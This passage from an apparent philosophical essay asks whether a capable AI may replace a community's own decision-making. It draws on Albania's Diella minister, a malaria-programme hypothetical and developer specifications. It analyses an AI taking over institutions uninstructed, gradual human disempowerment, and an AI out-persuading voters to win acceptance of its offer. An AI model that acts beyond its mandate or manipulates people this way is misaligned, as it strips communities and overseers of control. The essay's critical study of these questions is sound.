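The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. No court had convicted any of the accused when the investigation appeared, and the tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's development. There is also no sign that anyone used Diella to commit fraud. According to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*, Rama has defended AKSHI by saying it saved citizens more than €600 million and 7,000 years of queueing. The savings and the accusations could both be real.

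The case does weaken Rama's main argument for Diella. He often says that Albania is a nation of cousins and that technology has no friends to favour. But the data is chosen, and the software maintained and adjusted, by people who may favour their friends. If the prosecutors are right, moving decisions from procurement offices to AKSHI would have replaced one set of corruptible officials with another. It would also have put the decisions closer to the prime minister, to whom AKSHI reports directly.

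### Authorisation and control

Albania's own government adopted Diella, and Microsoft and OpenAI only supplied technology, so no outsider imposed it on the country. If the government's consent were all that mattered, nobody would have reason to object on grounds of self-determination.

But a government can authorise a system that its citizens do not control. Albanians re-elected Rama's party in May 2025, but he did not announce the virtual minister until September, so they had no chance to vote on it. Parliament then approved the cabinet as a whole, without a separate vote on Diella. On Lovett and Zuehl's account of joint authorship, voters can hardly have authored a plan that nobody had put to them. Many decisions made between elections have the same defect, and representative government could not work without them. Citizens usually make up for it by watching what ministers do and removing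 those who do badly.

That is harder when citizens cannot tell what a system does or who is responsible for it. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil society organisations, found that the state's rules on AI offered technical guidance but no clear legal duties and no mechanism for oversight or liability. Suppose that Diella scores the bids for a road and an official approves the result without checking it. The official could blame the software, AKSHI could say that it only runs the platform, and Rama could say that he never delegated the decision. Voters could still remove Rama, but they would have learned little about whether the tender was honest. Bosnian parties similarly avoided responsibility when the High Representative imposed laws that they did not want to defend.

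Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish AI that a government controls from AI that citizens control, for instance through a local data trust or an assembly that oversees how a system is used. They accept that a government can set enforceable standards, but warn that it may overlook local knowledge or pursue its own aims. Te Hiku is closer to citizen control, although it falls short of that for Māori speakers outside its five tribes. Albania's government controls Diella, but much of the technology is in private hands.

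The two projects also differed in how they treated the people whose voices they used. Te Hiku's licence limits the use of recordings to what the speakers agreed to. Diella has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (Tirana Times, 2026) reports that Bisha sued the Albanian government in February 2026, alleging that it had used them unlawfully.

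A defender of Diella can fairly say that Albanians had little control over procurement before. If officials sell contracts to their friends, citizens have already lost control of the decision, and software that applied published rules to every bid might give some of it back. Daily Maverick asks who would care about Diella's legal title if it did the job better than a human minister. A losing bidder would care, because she needs to know whose decision she can challenge. But it is still worth asking whether the software does the job better, and the government could test this by having Diella and ordinary officials score the same bids separately and letting outsiders compare the results.

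Even a successful trial would show only that Diella was good at scoring bids. For citizens to control it, the government would also have to publish the scoring rules, name the official who answers for each award, and give losing bidders the records they need to appeal. Someone independent of AKSHI would need to be able to inspect the system, and parliament would need the power to switch it off. Albanians could have this control without building their own language model, just as Te Hiku used Nvidia's software instead of writing its own.

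## Whether the claim limits an AI that could solve a society's problems

Diella had a title but no authority, and Te Hiku's software only writes down what people say. Neither is much like the helper for whom the non-instrumental claim matters most, one that understands a place thoroughly and gives up nothing by helping. A far more capable AI might fit that description. The argument that it should still hold back has three premises and a conclusion:

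1. Self-rule has value apart from its results.
2. An outside problem-solver that replaces a community's institutions removes some of that value.
3. The solver's competence, goodwill and low cost do not restore it.
4. So there is a pro tanto limit on an AI's replacing a community's institutions, however good its results would be.

The conclusion applies only when an AI replaces a community's own decision-making. If an AI invents a cheaper water filter and publishes the design, the town's water problem gets smaller and the council can still make every decision it could before. Residents may miss the satisfaction of inventing the filter, but nobody has a claim to keep a problem unsolved just so the community can vote on it.

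### Testing the premises

Support for the first premise comes mostly from thought experiments. Walzer's Swedish chemical is a poor example because it tampers with people's minds. Lovett and Zuehl's algorithm is a better one because it writes perfectly just laws without altering anyone's mind. Many readers will feel that a society that adopted it had given something up, but others will not, and no experiment could prove them wrong. Villagers in Indonesia were happier when they had voted on their projects, but happiness is also a result, and an AI might produce it another way. Margalit and Raz would reject the premise as it stands because they value self-government only for what it does for a group's members.

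Even if the premise is true, it does not follow that an outsider should stand back. Someone who values self-rule might want as much of it as possible, and so might let an AI overrule one council to strengthen ten others. That conclusion also requires that each community's self-rule belong to that community, so that nobody else may trade it away. Altman and Wellman meet this requirement by starting from a right to self-rule instead of its value, but they grant that right only to states that adequately protect human rights.

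How much a community loses under the second premise depends on whether the AI only lays the pipes or also chooses the route and the price. Many real arrangements would fall in between. For example, the AI might draft three plans and the council might pick one. The council would make the final decision, but the AI would already have ruled out most of the possibilities by drafting the plans. Similarly, the Haitian members of the recovery commission could vote on projects, but donors had written them.

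The third premise is right about competence. On the joint authorship account, a stranger who builds a water system well does not make the residents its authors. The premise is weaker on goodwill, since a respectful AI would insult people less than an arrogant one, and insult is a large part of what Altman and Wellman think is wrong with a takeover. The passage of time is a bigger problem for the premise. On Stilz's account, residents might come to affirm an AI that served them well, as they might an agency. Their grandchildren might then have lost nothing, although the people whose council the AI pushed aside would still have had a complaint.

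The problem tends to get worse when help takes few resources to provide. An aid agency eventually runs out of engineers, which limits how much of a town's business it can take over even if it has no principles about self-rule.

### What differs from a human helper

A foreign ministry that sends engineers abroad usually wants something for its own country. An AI has no country, but its developer has interests. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its AI system Claude to have, acknowledges that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success. Governments can also put pressure on developers. According to the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude in February 2026 for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of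 Americans, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. A health ministry abroad that depended on such a system would have had no part in the dispute, however it affected the service. The ministry therefore needs to trust not only the AI's goodwill but also the people who can retrain the system or switch it off, and the governments that can put pressure on them.

An AI that has solved one town's water problem can take on its schools with little extra effort, and then do both in the next town. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) judges how much power one party has over others by its degree, scope and concentration, which mean roughly how strongly it affects them, how much of their lives it reaches and how many people it covers. A water agency may have a high degree of power over a town but very little scope. As an AI takes on more services in more towns, the scope and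 concentration of its power both grow, even if each takeover looks reasonable by itself. Lazar thinks this kind of power can threaten collective self-determination as well as individual liberty and equality, so it matters who holds the power and not only whether they use it well.

Suppose a council decides 20 kinds of question and an AI would decide each kind slightly better. Handing over the first does the council little harm. But few capable people will stand for election to a council with two kinds of question left, so the nineteenth handover probably does much more harm. Someone who weighs gains and losses one handover at a time may approve all 20 without noticing that the town has stopped governing itself.

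In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions in steps like these, without any AI seizing power. Governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does the work and produces the revenue, they have less reason to serve people, and elections alone may not make up for it. Deaton's argument about aid is similar, since a government funded by foreigners can more easily neglect its citizens. Both arguments are predictions about results, so they would not trouble someone who was certain that the AI would keep serving people well. But if that person were wrong, people who had lost their leverage could not correct the mistake.

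A single system could also end up advising every society at once, and its mistakes would then affect all of them. Malawi restored its fertiliser subsidy against the advice of donors, and other governments could watch what happened. If every finance ministry had relied on the same adviser, fewer countries would have tried anything different. A town's residents would also be a tiny share of the system's users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", but helping to shape a system for the whole world is not much like voting for a town council. Anthropic's constitution is unusually public, but as Lawfare observed, it remains to be seen whether outsiders who examine it will have real authority to amend it.

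*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that communities customise their AI systems and that many separate bodies oversee them. (The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.) This would help with the sameness if the town can change the system's goals as well as its language and tone. It would help less with an error in the underlying model, which every customised version would share.

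Human helpers also tend to leave. Even the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia has lasted more than thirty years, but governments keep discussing how to close it. An AI could stay indefinitely, and after a generation the town may have nobody who remembers how to run the pumps.

In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested how a very powerful system might help people without running their lives. He thought that law exists less to make everything turn out well than to give people a predictable setting in which to plan their own futures. A powerful AI could likewise improve the background conditions, almost as if it had changed the laws of nature, and leave people to manage within them. For instance, it might make cholera harmless and leave the council to manage the water pipes. This approach is attractive for cholera,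 which nobody wants, but many background conditions are matters of political dispute. An AI that set the rules of inheritance would have made a larger decision than most councils ever do, even if it then stayed out of daily life.

### Whether the AI is an outsider

An AI that residents use themselves may not be an outsider. *Self-governing systems* (2025) describes eco-villages where residents set the aims, such as sharing water fairly, while AI components manage the flows and recommend changes to policy. The central concern it raises about such groups is whether the AI works for their members or acts as a proxy for somebody outside.

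That worry fits the definition of an outside problem-solver, which depends on whether the solver answers to the community. A system that the council can instruct, inspect and switch off is no more an outsider than an engineer it employs. Lazar adds that if designers or deployers effectively control a system, they hold power over the people it affects. If the system has learned its own behaviour and works too fast and on too large a scale for them to control, it may hold that power itself. A town's AI might therefore stop being the council's tool after its developer sends out an update that nobody in the town asked for.

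The case is harder when no council is involved and each of a town's 8,000 voters privately asks the same assistant whether to support the reservoir. Each has freely chosen her adviser, and a slight lean in its answers would hardly affect any one of them. But Lazar points out that in an evenly divided electorate, a tiny influence on each voter can add up to a great deal of power over all of them. The town's institutions are still in place and residents can still vote however they like, but one adviser, not answerable to them as a group, may have decided the result. They would be better off with several advisers that did not all lean the same way.

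### The four forms of outside action

Help on request raises the fewest difficulties, as long as the council can end the arrangement in practice. A very capable system makes that harder, because the council needs someone who understands the plans well enough to reject them, but will be tempted to cut that position to save money. *Self-governing systems* requires consent to shared rules to be legitimate, informed and revocable. A council that has dismissed its last engineer may meet these conditions only formally.

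Human helpers can defend attaching conditions to their help by pointing to their limited resources. A lender needs its money back, and an agency with 40 engineers has to decide where to send them. A developer that could use AI to extend a malaria programme to another region for almost nothing has less reason to demand something in return. It might fairly insist on safeguards against misuse, but demanding the region's patient records, or control over which medicines it buys, would be using people's illness to get something else. If only two or three companies could provide the service, the region would have about as little freedom to refuse as a government with three weeks of reserves.

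The argument applies in full only to replacement, which with AI may happen without anyone deciding on it. Officials could start by asking a system for advice and end up signing whatever it produces, as in the imagined road tender that Diella scored and an official approved without checking.

### When accepting an offer is a community's own decision

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them towards their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines the goals. A community's ability to refuse an AI's offer can make the offer seem safer than it is, because an AI trying to get its offer accepted can argue for it, and the best current systems argue very well.

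Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the studies of political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. The strongest newcomers were 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who were initially opposed, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the human groups.

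Suppose 700 of a town's 1,000 voters oppose an AI's offer to run the waterworks. Each opponent has one such conversation just before voting, and the 300 supporters don't change their minds. At the AI's rate, the offer would win by 636 votes to 364. At the human rates, it would get between 468 and 538 votes and might lose. This is only an illustration, because people care more about their own water than about a policy in a paid survey, and they would also hear from neighbours on the other side.

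Persuading a council does not coerce it, and a council that changes its mind for good reasons has still made its own decision. But an AI may persuade people without giving them good reasons. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which fell to about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds. Under those limits it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

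The AI's effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. A council that signs a thirty-year contract on the evening of the presentation may therefore commit the town based on opinions that will have mostly reverted by the following year. In the fourth study, people who talked to an AI gave more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the original donations had already been made.

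These findings suggest some fairly easy protections. The council could vote twice, several months apart, and ask for proposals short enough to check line by line. It could also have an engineer or a second AI argue the other side. These steps wouldn't guarantee a wise choice, but they would make an acceptance much better evidence of what the town wants. In the experiments, researchers told AI systems to persuade strangers one at a time, so a council that meets in public might well be harder to persuade. An AI told to present the options evenly might also do less damage, though a system convinced that its help would save lives has an obvious motive to argue for it.

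### A health programme that saves fewer lives

In a hypothetical region of a million people, malaria would kill 1,000 people a year if nobody did anything. The local health programme prevents 800 of these deaths, and an AI-run programme would prevent 950. If the AI defers to the local programme, 150 more people die each year than would die under the AI-run programme.

In advance, each resident faces an extra risk of death of about 1 in 6,700 a year, which people might reasonably accept for something they valued. Afterwards, the harm falls entirely on the 150 people who died and their families. Many of the 150 would be too young to vote, because malaria is more likely to kill young children than adults, and the officials whose standing the AI respected might not lose anyone.

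Those who died, or their parents, could say that the AI's developer wronged them by withholding help that would have cost almost nothing. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A human donor can plead that money is limited, but an AI that could run the programme at negligible cost cannot. Anyone defending the decision to withhold help has to say that self-rule is of comparable importance. T. M. Scanlon's approach to ethics, which compares individual people's complaints instead of adding them up, makes that hard to believe. A mother who loses a child has a far stronger complaint than any resident who loses a one-in-a-million share in running the health service. If we instead compare what each resident could expect beforehand, we are weighing a small risk against a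 small share of control, and the two are much closer. Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right, and the choice greatly affects whether self-rule can justify withholding the help.

There are also better arrangements than full deference or a takeover. The table shows total deaths over ten years under several of them. In the last row, the AI advises the local programme, which prevents 800 deaths in the first year, 860 in the second and 920 in each later year.

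| Arrangement | Deaths over ten years |
|---|---|
| Local programme, unchanged | 2,000 |
| AI-run programme throughout | 500 |
| AI for three years, then the local programme as good as before | 1,550 |
| AI for three years, then a local programme that prevents only 700 deaths a year | 2,250 |
| Local programme with the AI's advice | 980 |

A time limit makes a takeover easier to justify, but only if the local programme survives. If nurses leave and clinics close during the three years, the region can end up with more deaths than it would have had without the AI. On these figures, that happens if the local programme prevents fewer than about 736 deaths a year after it resumes.

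A right to take the programme back is valuable for health as well as self-rule. Suppose the AI service fails for one year in ten, perhaps because the developer withdraws it. About 650 people die over the decade if the region has kept its own programme in reserve, compared with about 1,450 if it has dismantled it. The reserve costs money in the nine years when the service works, so an AI that looked only at this year's deaths might recommend closing it.

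The advisory arrangement changes the argument most, because once the local programme has improved, the AI would save only 30 more lives a year by taking over, not 150. A more capable AI should also give better advice, so its competence is partly a reason against taking over. A region that chose advice would still have 480 more deaths over the decade than under a complete takeover, but that loss is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

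A vote also matters, because if the residents have considered both programmes and 60 percent prefer their own, they have partly chosen the loss, though the other 40 percent and the children have not. The AI could still treat families who came to it. If two-fifths of families did so and deaths were evenly spread, it would save about 60 of the 150 people without overruling anyone. Unlike the NGO in Uganda, it would have to avoid recruiting the local programme's staff.

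If the region refused even advice and stopped families from seeking treatment elsewhere, the case for respecting its decision would be weak. Rawls's cut-off for the duty of assistance limits what others owe a people, but it does not entitle that people's government to turn help away from the sick. If nobody had asked the region, the case for a takeover would be weak, because asking would take only days and an AI could offer emergency treatment in the meantime.

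### What developers instruct their systems to do

An AI system acts on its developer's instructions as well as on moral arguments. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, comes close to ruling out an AI that decides for itself to rescue a society. A model should consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets its instructions, but must never act directly to benefit humanity unless explicitly told to. If a user has fallen out with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but may not write to the colleague itself. It must stay within the scope of action agreed with the user, even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest, and every such agreement must include a time when the model stops. OpenAI also commits to not allowing its models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes".

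These rules are from the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI has since revised. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the August 2026 update. Its main changes concern conversations with teenagers, questions that rest on false premises, and clarity about what the models can do. None of these is relevant to unrequested help.

The rule against acting uninstructed protects the user better than it protects a community. Suppose a foreign charity tells a model to take over a region's malaria programme, choose the villages and hire the drivers. The model can do all this within the scope of an explicit instruction, even though the region's people never asked for it. OpenAI's rule prevents the AI from taking on the role uninstructed, but it doesn't prevent a human outsider from assigning it. The commitment on civic participation might apply if the programme made the health ministry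 irrelevant, but it could also be read as aimed at things like election interference, in which case it would not cover a well-run clinic.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as adults who can decide what is good for them, and to put human oversight of AI above Claude's other values for now. But that oversight is a check on the AI and does not give every affected community a say. The instructions Anthropic expects Claude to weigh come from the company itself, the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it, and residents of the region might not be among them.

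Anthropic wants Claude to avoid damaging the mechanisms that support good government, public discussion and collective decisions, and allows it to help people improve them. As part of pluralism, it also wants Claude to help people on their own terms, be wary of making the world less diverse, and honour existing institutions. This is closer to the town council's concerns than anything in OpenAI's rules, but it does not settle the malaria case, in which the AI would save 150 lives a year without damaging any election or court. One reader could take it as a reason to ask the health ministry first, while another could decide that caring for the sick matters more than respecting a mediocre programme. Anthropic also wrote the document for its general-access models and says that some specialised ones do not fully fit it, so a system built to run health services might operate under different instructions.

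Both documents are clearer about active harm to a community's institutions than about unrequested help that makes those institutions unnecessary. Either company could narrow this gap with a modest rule that its model ask, before taking over public work, whether the institution responsible for that work has agreed and can end the arrangement. The model could not always verify the answer, since a charity might lie and a minister might speak for very few people, but a charity that had never asked the ministry would have to either admit it or lie.
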